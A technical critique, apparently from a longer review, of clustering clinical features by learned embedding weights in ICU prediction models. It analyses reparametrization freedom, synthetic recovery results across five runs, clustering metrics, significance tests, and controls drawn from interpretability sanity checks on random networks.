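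Sergeev and colleagues do not constrain the lengths of the embedding weights. Bouhsine's broader advice, that a distance is meaningful only if the training objective makes it so, still applies to their method.

### How much freedom the clinical model has

These results assume that a linear layer directly follows the embedding. The group networks of Kuznetsova and colleagues are FT-Transformers, a more complicated design for tabular data that Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*. Each network appends a learned summary vector to its feature embeddings. This vector collects information from the features, and its final state is the network's output.

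It collects the information through attention. The network multiplies each embedding by one matrix to determine how much weight the feature gets, and by another to determine what the feature contributes. On their own, these two matrices could undo any stretch, but two other parts of the network can prevent this:

- A **residual connection** adds a layer's input to its output, so a stretched embedding also bypasses the matrices that would undo the stretch.
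- **Layer normalization** shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After most stretches the result is different, and the next matrix cannot correct it.

Gorishniy and colleagues had to remove the first normalization to get good performance, so the first attention matrices act directly on the embeddings. The remaining freedom depends on how many layers follow.

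With a single layer, almost all of this freedom remains. The network uses only the summary vector, so the features' residual connections don't affect the output. The embeddings affect it only through the two attention matrices, which can absorb any invertible $D$ that leaves the initial summary vector unchanged. This condition fixes only 64 of the 4,096 degrees of freedom of a 64-by-64 matrix. Sergeev and colleagues used a single layer in their test on synthetic data. Kuznetsova and colleagues tried one and two layers for circulatory failure, and up to three for mortality.

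With two or more layers, the features' own vectors continue into normalized layers, which rules out most stretches. Rotations and a common rescaling are still possible, but neither changes which features are closest. However, one can also add the same number to every entry of a vector, because layer normalization subtracts the mean. This number can be any weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it can differ between features. In the example, adding each point's second coordinate to both of its coordinates leaves A and B in place but moves C to (2, 4), about 4.5 away from A, so A is again closest to B. Subtracting the mean of each bias and weight vector before clustering would remove this freedom.

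The separate networks for each group create a further problem, since each could absorb a different transformation. Even rotations can then change the distances between groups. Suppose A and C are in one group and B is in another, and only B's group makes a quarter turn around the origin. B moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The distance between A and C is still 2, but B is now only 1 away from C, so a fresh run of K-means would put B with C. Clustering relies on comparisons between groups, and those distances can be undefined even when distances within each group are well defined.

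The freedom also depends on the nonlinear function between the embeddings and the group networks. If this function only sets negative entries to zero, each coordinate can still be stretched by a positive factor, as in the first example. If it starts with one matrix shared by all features, that matrix can compensate only for a stretch common to all of them. If it has separate weights for each feature, each feature could have its own transformation, and the distances would be almost entirely arbitrary. Anyone interpreting the groups should therefore check the form of this function and the number of layers.

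This assumes that the groups stay fixed. If someone stretched the weights during training, the next clustering step might assign the features to different groups, which would change the predictions. The learning procedure as a whole therefore depends on distances, because the clustering rule uses them. But this dependence doesn't show that nearby features have similar roles.

### What determines the distances in practice

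Although many sets of weights would give the same predictions, each training run ends with only one. Several things determine which.

Before training, each feature's weight vector has 64 random entries, so the vectors are all about equally far apart, with distances typically within 10% of their average. Any meaningful pattern in the distances has to come from training.

It is not obvious that training makes the distances between weight vectors meaningful. In a simpler model that first averages the embeddings of all features, every bias vector contributes equally to the average, so the prediction error shifts all of them by the same amount in the same direction. The differences between the biases would never change, and clustering by bias alone would only group features by their random starting values. Attention weakens this effect by weighting features differently, but features in the same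 group network may still receive similar shifts whatever their medical role. The vectors in each group would then tend to move together, which could help explain why some of the published groups never change from their starting point.

In *Unlocking the Transferability of Tokens in Deep Models for Tabular Data*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested what ordinary training does to embeddings. They created six features with four categories each and made the categories of some features correspond exactly, as if every firefighter in the data were male. After training, the vectors of corresponding categories were no closer together than other vectors, and some vectors of pure noise features lay next to those of informative features. They explain that a sufficiently powerful network can predict well even from random embeddings, so training need not make the embeddings meaningful.

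The first test used a linear layer with separate weights for each feature, which allows more freedom than a Transformer that processes all features with the same matrices. The second test used a three-layer Transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings, trained on real banking data. Again, ordinary training did not arrange the categories of job, education and marital status in a recognizable order. Meaningful patterns appeared in both tests after training included a penalty that pulls together the average embeddings of customers with the same outcome. The evidence consists of two-dimensional plots, and the banking test compares categories within a feature rather than different features. Even so, the results suggest that meaningful distances need a training objective that produces them.

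Many models use weight decay, which penalizes large weights. When it covers both the embedding weights and the next layer, it limits stretching much as the separate penalties do in matrix factorization. But Gorishniy and colleagues exempt the embedding weights. Penalizing only the next layer doesn't determine the embeddings' scale, because lengthening the embeddings always allows smaller weights in that layer, which lowers the penalty.

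Two versions of a model that make the same predictions can still change differently during training. In the first example, squeezing an axis to a third of its length makes the gradient along it three times as large. With plain gradient descent, the model then learns nine times as fast along that axis, measured in the original coordinates. The Adam optimizer, which Sergeev and colleagues use, largely evens out gradient sizes, so the factor is closer to three. The final distances therefore depend partly on the optimizer and on when training stops.

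The clustering penalty gives distances a direct role in training, as Bouhsine recommends. However, rescaling a coordinate can reduce the penalty. Suppose A and C form one group and B another. Dividing the second coordinate by ten brings C within 0.2 of A and reduces the penalty from about 0.32 to 0.03. The next layer can multiply that coordinate by ten again, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Where the architecture allows such rescaling, the model can therefore make groups look compact even if their members have nothing in common.

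Kuznetsova and colleagues rescale each numerical feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. They don't clip outliers, so a few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation. The weight vector must then be longer for an ordinary change in the feature to have the same effect. The bias vector depends on which value of the feature is set to zero. If zero stood for a value one standard deviation below the average, the same model would have the bias vector $b_f - w_f$ instead of $b_f$. Clustering by bias alone therefore compares features at their average values, and a different reference point could give different groups.

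### Comparing features by their effects

Cain suggests removing the arbitrary part of the distances by whitening the vectors, which transforms them so that they are equally spread out in all directions. This cancels any stretch that all features share. Whitening could work for HiRID, although it would not correct for separate transformations in each group. It is useless for MIMIC-III, because whitening 18 independent vectors in 64 dimensions makes all of them equally far apart.

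Another option is to measure distances after the next layer has processed the embeddings. In the first example, B becomes (6, 0) and C becomes (2, 6), with or without the stretch. A is 6 away from B and about 6.3 away from C, so it is closer to B in both cases. But if the layer after that is also linear, the same problem arises one step later. Only comparing the predictions themselves avoids it completely.

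To find out whether features $i$ and $j$ work together, one can change each of them alone and then both at once:

$$I_{ij} = f(\text{both changed}) - f(i \text{ changed}) - f(j \text{ changed}) + f(\text{neither changed}) ,$$

where $f$ is the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's risk is 10%. It rises to 14% with a higher heart rate, to 18% with higher lactate and to 30% with both. The interaction is 30 − 14 − 18 + 10 = 8 percentage points, so the two changes together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging the size of this interaction over many patients gives a score for each pair of features, and no rewriting of the weights can change it as long as the predictions stay the same.

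Features can also play similar roles without interacting. To detect this, one can raise one feature at a time by one standard deviation in many patients and record how much the prediction changes. Two features are similar if their effects tend to be large in the same patients and small in the same patients. For HiRID this takes 232 predictions per patient and time step, one for the original record and one for each feature, compared with 26,797 for testing all pairs for interactions.

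The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If both changes together raised the risk to 24%, the interaction would be 2 percentage points, but it would be almost zero on the log-odds scale, which many models use internally. Changing one feature alone can also create impossible patients, for example by raising the mean blood pressure while leaving the systolic and diastolic values unchanged. A model's response to such a patient may be a poor guide to how it responds to real ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing closely linked measurements together or by replacing values with those of similar patients.

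Such measures could also test the weight-based groups. If features with nearby weights had more similar effects on the predictions than features paired at random, the distances would carry meaning in that model, even though theory does not require them to. Sergeev and colleagues do not report this comparison.

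## Testing recovery on synthetic data with known groups

Nobody knows the true feature groups in hospital data, or whether there are any. Researchers can instead create artificial data, choose which features belong together, and check whether the method finds those groups, as Sergeev and colleagues did in one test.

### The artificial data

The synthetic dataset contains 10,000 time series, each with six features and 20 time steps. Each feature follows a smooth random curve drawn from a Gaussian process, a model whose settings control the curve's amplitude and how fast it fluctuates. These settings differ between features. For example, feature 3 has seven times the amplitude of feature 4.

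The true groups are the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. The model has to predict a label $y$, which is 1 if two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} x_{t,1}\,x_{t,2} > \kappa_{1,2} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{20} x_{t,3}\,x_{t,4} > \kappa_{3,4} .$$

Each threshold $\kappa$ is the median of its sum, so each condition holds for half of the series, and about a quarter of all series have the label 1.

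No feature predicts the label on its own. When feature 1 is high, for example, its product with feature 2 is equally likely to be positive or negative, depending on the sign of feature 2. The model therefore has to combine the two, which makes this a sensible test of whether features that work together end up with similar embedding weights. The label does not depend on the third pair, features 5 and 6, which count as a group only because both are irrelevant. There is no obvious reason training would make their weights similar.

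The model was a small version of the one used for hospital data, with 6-dimensional embeddings and a single attention layer. Sergeev and colleagues used hard K-means with k-means++ starting centres and left out the clustering penalty. Training therefore minimized only the prediction error and did not constrain the distances between weights, so two runs could learn the same predictions but produce different groups.

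For comparison, they also applied K-means directly to the data, which they call static clustering. They described each feature by its raw values, or by averages over time, over the series or over both, and attached the labels. The labels are identical for every feature, so they add nothing to the distance between any two features. The curves are unrelated, so the input to static clustering contained no information about the pairs, and the method could find them only by chance.

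A fairer simple method would multiply the two features in each of the 15 possible pairs, sum the products over time, and correlate each sum with the label. Only {1,2} and {3,4} would show a clear correlation. The paper's abstract reports better results than static clustering, but that is a low standard because this simple method would also find those pairs.

### Three scores for a grouping

The **adjusted Rand index** (ARI) compares two groupings by looking at pairs of features. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of features that are in true group $i$ and learned group $j$, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of these groups, and let $n$ be the number of features. In the form that *Optimal Variable Clustering for High-Dimensional Matrix Valued Data* (2021) gives,

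$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac12 (A + B) - E}, \qquad S = \sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad A = \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2},\quad B = \sum_j \binom{b_j}{2},\quad E = \frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}} .$$

$S$ is the number of feature pairs that share a group in both groupings, while $A$ and $B$ are the numbers that share a group in each one. $E$ is the expected value of $S$ if the features were shuffled at random among groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains that a negative score means less agreement than chance would give. Sergeev and colleagues describe the ARI as the number of permutations needed to turn one grouping into the other, but the formula in their appendix compares pairs.

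ARI values between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret. According to *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand* (2019), two groupings with an ARI of 0.82 do not necessarily agree more closely than two others with an ARI of 0.73, because the chance level can differ. The ARI also treats all features as equally important. The groupings {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,6} and {1,3}, {2,4}, {5,6} both score 0.17, although the first recovers {1,2}, a pair that determines the label, and the second recovers only the irrelevant pair {5,6}.

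**Normalised mutual information** (NMI) measures how much a feature's learned group reveals about its true group:

$$\text{NMI}(u,v) = \frac{I(u,v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}} .$$

Here $I$ is the information shared by the groupings $u$ and $v$, and the entropy $H$ measures how finely each one divides the features. The score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't corrected for chance and favours groupings with many groups. If each of the six features had its own group, the NMI would be 0.78 and the ARI 0. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) discusses this bias and adds that the ARI can mislead when group sizes vary widely. In one of the hospital models, group sizes range from one feature to more than a hundred.

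The **silhouette score** does not use the true groups. For each feature, it compares the average distance to the other members of its group, $D_{\text{same}}$, with the average distance to the nearest other group, $D_{\text{nearest}}$:

$$\frac{D_{\text{nearest}} - D_{\text{same}}}{\max(D_{\text{nearest}}, D_{\text{same}})} .$$

A feature at distance 1 from its own group and 3 from the nearest other group scores 0.67. The average over all features measures how compact and well separated the groups are, but not whether they are correct.

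### Five runs

Sergeev and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of each score over five runs:

| Grouping | ARI | NMI | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.003 ± 0.000 |
| Random groups | 0.00 ± 0.57 | 0.40 ± 0.37 | −0.001 ± 0.002 |
| Learned weights | 0.23 ± 0.51 | 0.59 ± 0.29 | −0.001 ± 0.002 |
| Static, averages over series and time | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | −0.001 ± 0.002 |
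| Static, averages over series | −0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.110 ± 0.060 |
| Static, averages over time | −0.14 ± 0.20 | 0.39 ± 0.11 | 0.004 ± 0.005 |
| Static, raw values | −0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |

The learned weights have the best mean, but their spread is more than twice that mean. With six features, a few very different outcomes can produce this mean and spread.

Suppose first that every run splits the features into three pairs. The true grouping keeps 3 of the 15 possible pairs together, and so does the learned one, which gives $E = 3 \times 3 / 15 = 0.6$ and

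$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - 0.6}{3 - 0.6} .$$

The two groupings can share all three pairs, one pair or none. They cannot share exactly two, because the remaining two features would then be paired in both groupings. The only possible scores are therefore 1, 0.17 and −0.25.

Two combinations of five such scores average 0.25, close to the reported 0.23: one perfect run, three runs at 0.17 and one at −0.25, or two perfect runs and three at −0.25. No combination averages exactly 0.23, so at least one run must have produced groups of unequal size, which K-means allows.

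The reported standard deviation of 0.51 implies that exactly one of the five runs recovered the true groups. With at most three groups of any size, an imperfect grouping scores between −0.36 and 0.44. The standard deviation therefore could not have exceeded about 0.44 if no run had been perfect, and it would have been above 0.6 if two had been.

The same reasoning applies to the random groups. Their standard deviation of 0.57 requires at least one perfect grouping, and two would have raised the mean to at least 0.18, so random grouping also found the true groups once in five attempts. Six features can be split into three pairs in 15 ways, so five random splits have a 29% chance of including the correct one. The chance is lower if the group sizes also vary.

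The average is also inconclusive. Its standard error is $0.51/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.23$, so the mean is one standard error above zero. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.86, but it is only a rough guide with five such uneven scores. The 0.19 lead over the best static method is smaller than one standard error.

In their discussion, Sergeev and colleagues write that the method can recover the correct groups "for at least some initializations", which is accurate because one run did. In the conclusion, they call the model "capable of recovering ground-truth feature groups on synthetic data". This is true only in the sense that recovery is possible, which is also true of random grouping. In the list of contributions, they go further and write that the method "recovers ground-truth feature groups", without saying how often. Someone who read only that list would expect the method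 to normally recover the groups, but it failed in four of the five runs.

It is also unclear whether training found the pairs in the successful run. The random k-means++ start may already have contained them, since the groups do not always change during training. Reporting the ARI before and after training would settle this.

Even occasional recovery could be useful if one could recognize the successful run without knowing the true groups. A hospital that trains five models and gets five groupings has no true groups to check them against, so it would need another sign of success. The successful run might, for example, have the lowest prediction error, but Sergeev and colleagues do not report how well each of their five models predicted the label.

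### Why tidy clusters are no evidence

The true groups have a silhouette score of −0.003, slightly below the −0.001 for random groups. This difference is no larger than the variation between runs, so the score does not distinguish the correct grouping from a random one. Both values are close to zero, which means features are about as far from their own group as from the nearest other group.

Averaging each feature over the series gave by far the tidiest clusters (silhouette score 0.110), but they matched the true groups no better than chance (ARI −0.03). Random curves that fluctuate around zero almost cancel out when 10,000 of them are averaged, so K-means was probably clustering leftover noise.

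Sergeev and colleagues conclude that optimizing a score like the silhouette does not necessarily recover the true groups. This also limits what one can infer from their hospital models. They call one mortality model's clusters "well-formed", but compact clusters can be wrong, and they trained that model with the clustering penalty, which makes groups compact.

### A more demanding test

More features would make luck a much less likely explanation. There are 10,395 ways to split twelve features into six pairs, so even one perfect recovery would be hard to attribute to chance. A test as large as the HiRID dataset should also include many irrelevant features.

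Imrie and colleagues tested composite feature selection on 500 features, of which only two to four determined the label. They repeated each test ten times with 20,000 training examples. They measured recovery with a score called group similarity, which pairs each true group with the recovered group that matches it best and divides the number of features the two share by the number that appear in either. The score is the average over the true groups, with a penalty for surplus groups, and 1 means perfect recovery. For comparison, they also scored a method that is given exactly the features that matter but puts them all in one group.

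| Relationship between features | True groups | Learned groups | All relevant features in one group | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | {1,2}, {3,4} | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 0.50 | 95.5% |
| Overlapping pairs | {1,2}, {1,3} | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.67 | 97.4% |
| Separate pairs, correlated features | {1,4}, {7,10} | 0.47 ± 0.20 | 0.50 | 95.8% |

The first test closely resembles Sergeev and colleagues' test, since the label again depends on the products of two pairs. In this test, the method usually found the right groups, although it could have used up to five groups. When the pairs overlapped, it typically merged them into {1,2,3}. In the last test, each relevant feature had two close copies, and about half of the features the method selected were irrelevant. Prediction accuracy stayed above 95% throughout, so it could not be used to detect that the grouping had failed.

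Both difficulties are common in intensive care, where blood-pressure readings are strongly correlated and many features concern several organs. Testing soft groups would also need a different score, because the standard ARI requires each feature to belong to exactly one group. *Element-centric clustering comparison* proposes one that allows overlap, and *Adjusted Concordance Index, an extension of the Adjusted Rand index to fuzzy* (2015) adapts the ARI to degrees of membership.

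Correlation can also make a test easier if it defines the groups. Lifshitz and colleagues gave their method five noisy copies of one coordinate, five of another and ten features of pure noise. It separated the two informative groups at every level of correlation and noise they tried. But its starting groups came from clustering similar features, so they may already have been close to the true groups.

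Two parts of their test are worth copying. They varied the numbers of features and groups, and found that too few groups mixed noise with informative features while too many split the true groups. They also scored recovery only on the informative groups, so the way the method groups noise features doesn't affect the score. If Sergeev and colleagues scored their test this way, the result would no longer depend on whether features 5 and 6 end up together.

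The easiest change is to do more runs, because the six-feature model is tiny. If the mean and spread stayed the same, 20 runs would put the mean two standard errors above zero. For a method that succeeds only sometimes, the share of perfect recoveries is more informative than the mean. One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

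## Controls for starting weights and prediction accuracy

The synthetic test left open whether training had found the pairs or whether the random start already contained them. For the hospital data, Sergeev and colleagues published plots that help to answer this question. For six models, each with one fixed random seed, they show which group every feature belonged to throughout training:

| Model | What happened to the groups |
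|---|---|
| HiRID circulatory failure, soft GMM | No change from the start |
| HiRID mortality, K-means | Settled within the first few iterations, then constant |
| HiRID mortality, fuzzy K-means | Slow change, with one group steadily growing |
| MIMIC-III decompensation, fuzzy K-means | Four groups at first, all features in one group at the end |
| MIMIC-III mortality, K-means | No change from the start |
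| MIMIC-III mortality, fuzzy K-means | Gradual change, stable from about halfway |

### Groups that kept their starting members

In two of the six models, no feature ever changed group. Both models predicted best when k-means++ chose the starting centres, which it did from untrained, random weights. If no feature moves afterwards, the final groups reflect only those random weights, and features such as lactate and heart rate would share a group by chance.

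This matters most for circulatory failure. The soft GMM scored best of all learned groupings on that task, so its groups are the main ones Sergeev and colleagues interpret there.

The inference is strong but not certain, because the paper does not specify whether the published groups come from the plotted run, and other seeds might behave differently. The group sizes are also puzzling. Random vectors are all about equally far apart, so k-means++ should assign dozens of HiRID's 231 features to each of the five centres, yet three of the published groups contain only one feature each. Differences in vector length could explain this, as could some fitting of the GMM before the first plotted point. The released code should show how the starting groups arise.

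Sergeev and colleagues trained each model with three seeds but published one grouping per model. Comparing the groupings from all three seeds would also directly test whether they depend on the random starting weights. If they do, the groupings should be unrelated, with an adjusted Rand index near 0, whereas groupings that reflect the data or the task should resemble each other.

The authors explain the unchanged groups by the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Settling on groups early may help a model predict well, but the rest of the model would have just as much time to adapt to a nonsensical grouping that never changed.

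The geometry of random vectors offers a simpler explanation. Suppose all untrained vectors have length $r$ and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors with many entries. The distances from a feature to the centre of its own group of $m$ members, and to the centre of another group of $n$ members, are then

$$d_{\text{own}} = r\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{m}}\,, \qquad d_{\text{other}} = r\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}\,.$$

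Every feature is closest to the centre of its own group, whatever that group contains, because the feature helped determine where that centre lies. K-means would therefore leave any starting grouping unchanged.

This holds more firmly when the groups are small. The K-means model for MIMIC-III mortality divides 18 features into eight groups. In groups of two, a feature is 0.71$r$ from its own centre and 1.22$r$ from the others, so training would have to change its weights a great deal before it switched groups. The HiRID mortality model divides 231 features into five groups of about 46, and the distances are 0.99$r$ and 1.01$r$. Chance differences between random vectors are larger than this gap, so K-means would first move some features between groups and then settle.

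The plot for HiRID mortality shows this. If an iteration is one batch of patients, the weights had hardly changed by the time the groups settled, so these groups may also come mostly from the starting weights. That would be a problem for another prominent result, because this model had the best score on HiRID mortality.

### Groups that changed during training

The groups changed gradually only with fuzzy K-means, which Sergeev and colleagues consider particularly suitable for exploration. But this change alone does not show that the groups became more meaningful, since the way the algorithm computes its centres could also have caused it.

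Sergeev and colleagues write that models trained on the same task tend to find related groups. The two models for MIMIC-III mortality allow a small check of this claim, because both groupings are public. One model kept its starting groups and the other changed them. In the K-means model, 22 pairs of features share a group, and in the fuzzy K-means model, 28 do. Six pairs share a group in both models, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and the adjusted Rand index is 0.09. The two groupings are therefore almost unrelated, although both models predict about equally well.

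The most striking change was in the fuzzy K-means model for decompensation, which began with four groups and ended with all features in one. Sergeev and colleagues interpret this as a success because models without groups had predicted decompensation better than models with expert-defined groups. In their view, the method corrected a poor initial grouping and recovered the best arrangement.

However, fuzzy K-means can also merge its groups when there is nothing to find. In the standard algorithm, each centre is an average of all features,

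$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_f (p_f^k)^m\, u_f}{\sum_f (p_f^k)^m}\,,$$

where $p_f^k$ is the membership of feature $f$ in group $k$ and $m$ is now the fuzziness. If a feature is about equally far from all centres, it has about the same membership in every group and pulls all centres towards the same point.

The effect appears in a calculation with 18 equally distant vectors, four groups and a fuzziness of 2. Each centre starts as 100% one feature. After one round that feature's share falls to 53%, then to 32%, 16%, 8% and 6%. An equal share would be 5.6%, so after five rounds all four centres lie almost exactly at the average of all features. The calculation includes no outcome to predict, so the merging cannot be a discovery about decompensation.

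Once the centres nearly coincide, tiny differences determine which one is closest, and common software assigns exact ties to the first group. The published group that contains all the features is number 0, the first, although this could be a coincidence.

The fuzzy K-means model for MIMIC-III mortality used the same 18 features and still had eight groups at the end, so merging is not inevitable. The method slows the centres' movement and recalculates them only when a feature changes group, and either of these could stop the merging. The fuzziness may also have differed between the two models, but the paper does not report it for either.

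Even so, training alone probably could not have identified one group as best, because it includes no test of whether moving a feature would improve predictions. The search for good settings is more likely to have done so. If a model without groups predicts decompensation best, ranking settings by prediction quality will favour those under which the groups happen to merge. The search as a whole would then have reached the right answer, but trying $K=1$ would have been more direct.

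It is unclear whether having no groups is best. In the main results, the model without groups scores 0.387 and fuzzy K-means scores 0.386, as expected if the two models are almost the same. The hard GMM scores 0.381 there, but its top score in the comparison of GMM settings on this task is 0.391, higher than the score without groups. The list of "all features" in the merged group has only 15 entries and omits time, height and weight, so either the list is incomplete or those three features ended up elsewhere.

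Sergeev and colleagues speculate that groups are less useful for decompensation because the model makes a new prediction at every time step and may rely on how quickly all features change. But the model also makes a new prediction at every time step for circulatory failure on HiRID, where groups did improve predictions. The small number of features in MIMIC-III may explain the difference better.

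Running the clustering code on fixed random vectors would help separate these explanations. If the groups still merge with the decompensation model's settings, the clustering algorithm is responsible. If they merge only after training on decompensation, and not after training on mortality with the same settings, the paper's interpretation becomes much more plausible.

### What prediction accuracy can show

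Even groups that come from random weights might be worth having if they improved predictions. Sergeev and colleagues report the following AUPRC values, as means and standard deviations over three runs:

| Grouping | HiRID circulatory failure | HiRID mortality | MIMIC-III decompensation | MIMIC-III mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 ± 0.006 | 0.605 ± 0.006 | 0.387 ± 0.003 | 0.512 ± 0.008 |
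| Expert, measurement type | 0.402 ± 0.004 | 0.627 ± 0.019 | 0.380 ± 0.004 | 0.521 ± 0.001 |
| Expert, organ system | 0.406 ± 0.004 | 0.623 ± 0.012 | 0.374 ± 0.001 | 0.526 ± 0.006 |
| Hard K-means | 0.393 ± 0.006 | 0.631 ± 0.009 | 0.381 ± 0.002 | 0.525 ± 0.006 |
| Hard fuzzy K-means | 0.382 ± 0.010 | 0.629 ± 0.012 | 0.386 ± 0.007 | 0.523 ± 0.003 |
| Hard GMM | 0.399 ± 0.001 | 0.625 ± 0.006 | 0.381 ± 0.001 | 0.519 ± 0.011 |
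| Soft fuzzy K-means | 0.395 ± 0.002 | 0.615 ± 0.001 | 0.377 ± 0.006 | 0.521 ± 0.009 |
| Soft GMM | 0.403 ± 0.004 | 0.610 ± 0.022 | 0.380 ± 0.003 | 0.520 ± 0.006 |

The best learned groups perform about as well as the expert-defined ones on every task, as the authors claim. Of the 20 results with learned groups, 14 are better than those with no groups and 6 are worse, including all five for decompensation. The gains are small, at most 0.015 for circulatory failure and 0.026 for HiRID mortality.

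The p-values for these 20 comparisons are weak evidence. Four are below 0.05:

- soft GMM on circulatory failure (0.029)
- K-means on HiRID mortality (0.019)
- hard GMM on HiRID mortality (0.015)
- soft GMM on decompensation (0.046), where the groups made predictions *worse*

With 20 tests, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, and none of the four low p-values is close to that. This doesn't show that groups are useless. Four low values are more than expected from 20 independent tests, but the five tests on each task all use the same runs without groups, so they are not independent.

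Those reference runs come from the earlier paper by Kuznetsova and colleagues, who report five runs per model, not three. Sergeev and colleagues call their test "paired", probably by mistake, since runs from two separate studies have no natural pairs. For the hard GMM on HiRID mortality, an unpaired test of three runs against three, computed from the table's means and standard deviations, gives the published p-value. With five reference runs, the p-value would be about 0.009, still above the corrected threshold.

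Tuning may also have given the new models an advantage. For four of the five models with published comparisons of settings, the top score equals the score in the main results. If the settings were chosen using these scores rather than scores on separate validation patients, the results for learned groups are somewhat too optimistic.

A more basic problem is that all 20 tests compare learned groups with no groups. A significant difference would show that dividing the features helps, but not that this particular division does. Even random groups would have two advantages over no groups. A model with five groups has five small networks instead of one, so it has more learned numbers, and each network has fewer features to relate to each other.

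Neither paper reports a control with random groups, but the unchanged groups may have served as one by accident. If the soft GMM really kept its random starting groups, then random groups scored 0.403 on circulatory failure, compared with 0.406 for the physician-checked organ systems. On MIMIC-III mortality, the unchanged K-means groups scored 0.525 and the organ systems 0.526. Both models were tuned, so this is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that the choice of groups may hardly matter for accuracy.

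The earlier paper contains a similar hint. Kuznetsova and colleagues also tried a split with almost no medical content, which only separates numerical from categorical features. The labels are inconsistent. The main text and the lists of settings suggest that this is the row called "variable type", while an appendix describes the measurement split in these terms. The scores for the two failure tasks on HiRID are:

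| Grouping | Circulatory failure | Respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.598 |
| "Variable type" | 0.396 | 0.607 |
| "Measurement type" | 0.399 | 0.603 |
| Organ system | 0.406 | 0.607 |

If "variable type" means the numerical-versus-categorical split, grouping by it achieved 44% of the gain from grouping by organ system on circulatory failure and all of it on respiratory failure. If the appendix is right that the term refers to the other row, the shares are 61% and 56%. Either way, a large part of the benefit did not require medical knowledge.

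This split is not a random control, though. Numerical and categorical features enter the model in different forms, so there may be a technical reason to process them separately. The split also reduced accuracy on MIMIC-III decompensation, where the "variable type" row shows a score of 0.348, compared with 0.387 without groups. One therefore cannot assume that every random grouping would do well.

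### Plausible findings in untrained networks

Researchers in other areas of interpretability have already run the kind of control missing here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that researchers should similarly test interpretability methods on networks that cannot contain what the methods are meant to find.

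Its main experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a property from a network's internal activity. The first used BERT, a language model, and 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer distinguished positive from negative reviews much better than chance, but no layer of the trained model did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of what the probes found was therefore available without training BERT.

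When the probes classified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of the trained model did better than those of the random copies. A test with place names used a different control, which kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160m, another language model, and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, but the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the randomized ones. The control separated what the later layers had learned from what was already in their input. Because trained models can pass such tests, a failure is informative.

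Studies of sparse autoencoders more directly address whether people can name what a method finds. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activity as a combination of a few components from a large learned collection. Researchers ask a language model to describe what each component responds to, and score the description by how well it predicts the component's activity on other text.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with several random versions. One version had the weights from before training, while others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The study scored 100 components from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions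 scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

Another control gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance level, so the scoring could detect a complete lack of structure. The random networks had only passed on structure from the text. Many of their components responded to a single word, while those of trained models became more abstract in later layers. The usual scores did not reflect this difference, but a measure of how many different words activate a component did.

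Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed important parts of it at random values, or allowed them to move only slightly, and trained the rest. The best of these restricted versions came close to normal autoencoders:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
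| Recognizing a concept from single components | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one version, Korznikov and colleagues required each component's direction to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They tested this because they had noticed that the error of ordinary autoencoders soon stops falling while many directions remain near their starting values. They suspect "lazy" training, in which small adjustments to random components are enough to reduce the error. The same could happen to embedding weights, because a large model can adapt its later layers to almost any starting weights and so predict well even if the features stay in their random groups.

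They also created artificial data with 3,200 known components, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of these components, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. As in the synthetic tests of feature groups, a method could do well on its training objective without finding the true structure.

These experiments do not prove that the clinical groups are meaningless, because language models differ from hospital models and clustering weights is not the same as describing activity. But the clinical case is easier to test. A random language model still receives real text, and some of the structure in that text survives. Untrained embedding weights contain no information about patients, so any medical meaning that someone sees in groups of these weights must come from the observer.

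### Controls for a study of learned groups

Researchers who want to interpret learned groups could run the following controls. Each control removes one possible source of meaning and keeps most of the procedure unchanged.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | Save the groups before the first batch and after training, for every seed | The groups come from the starting weights |
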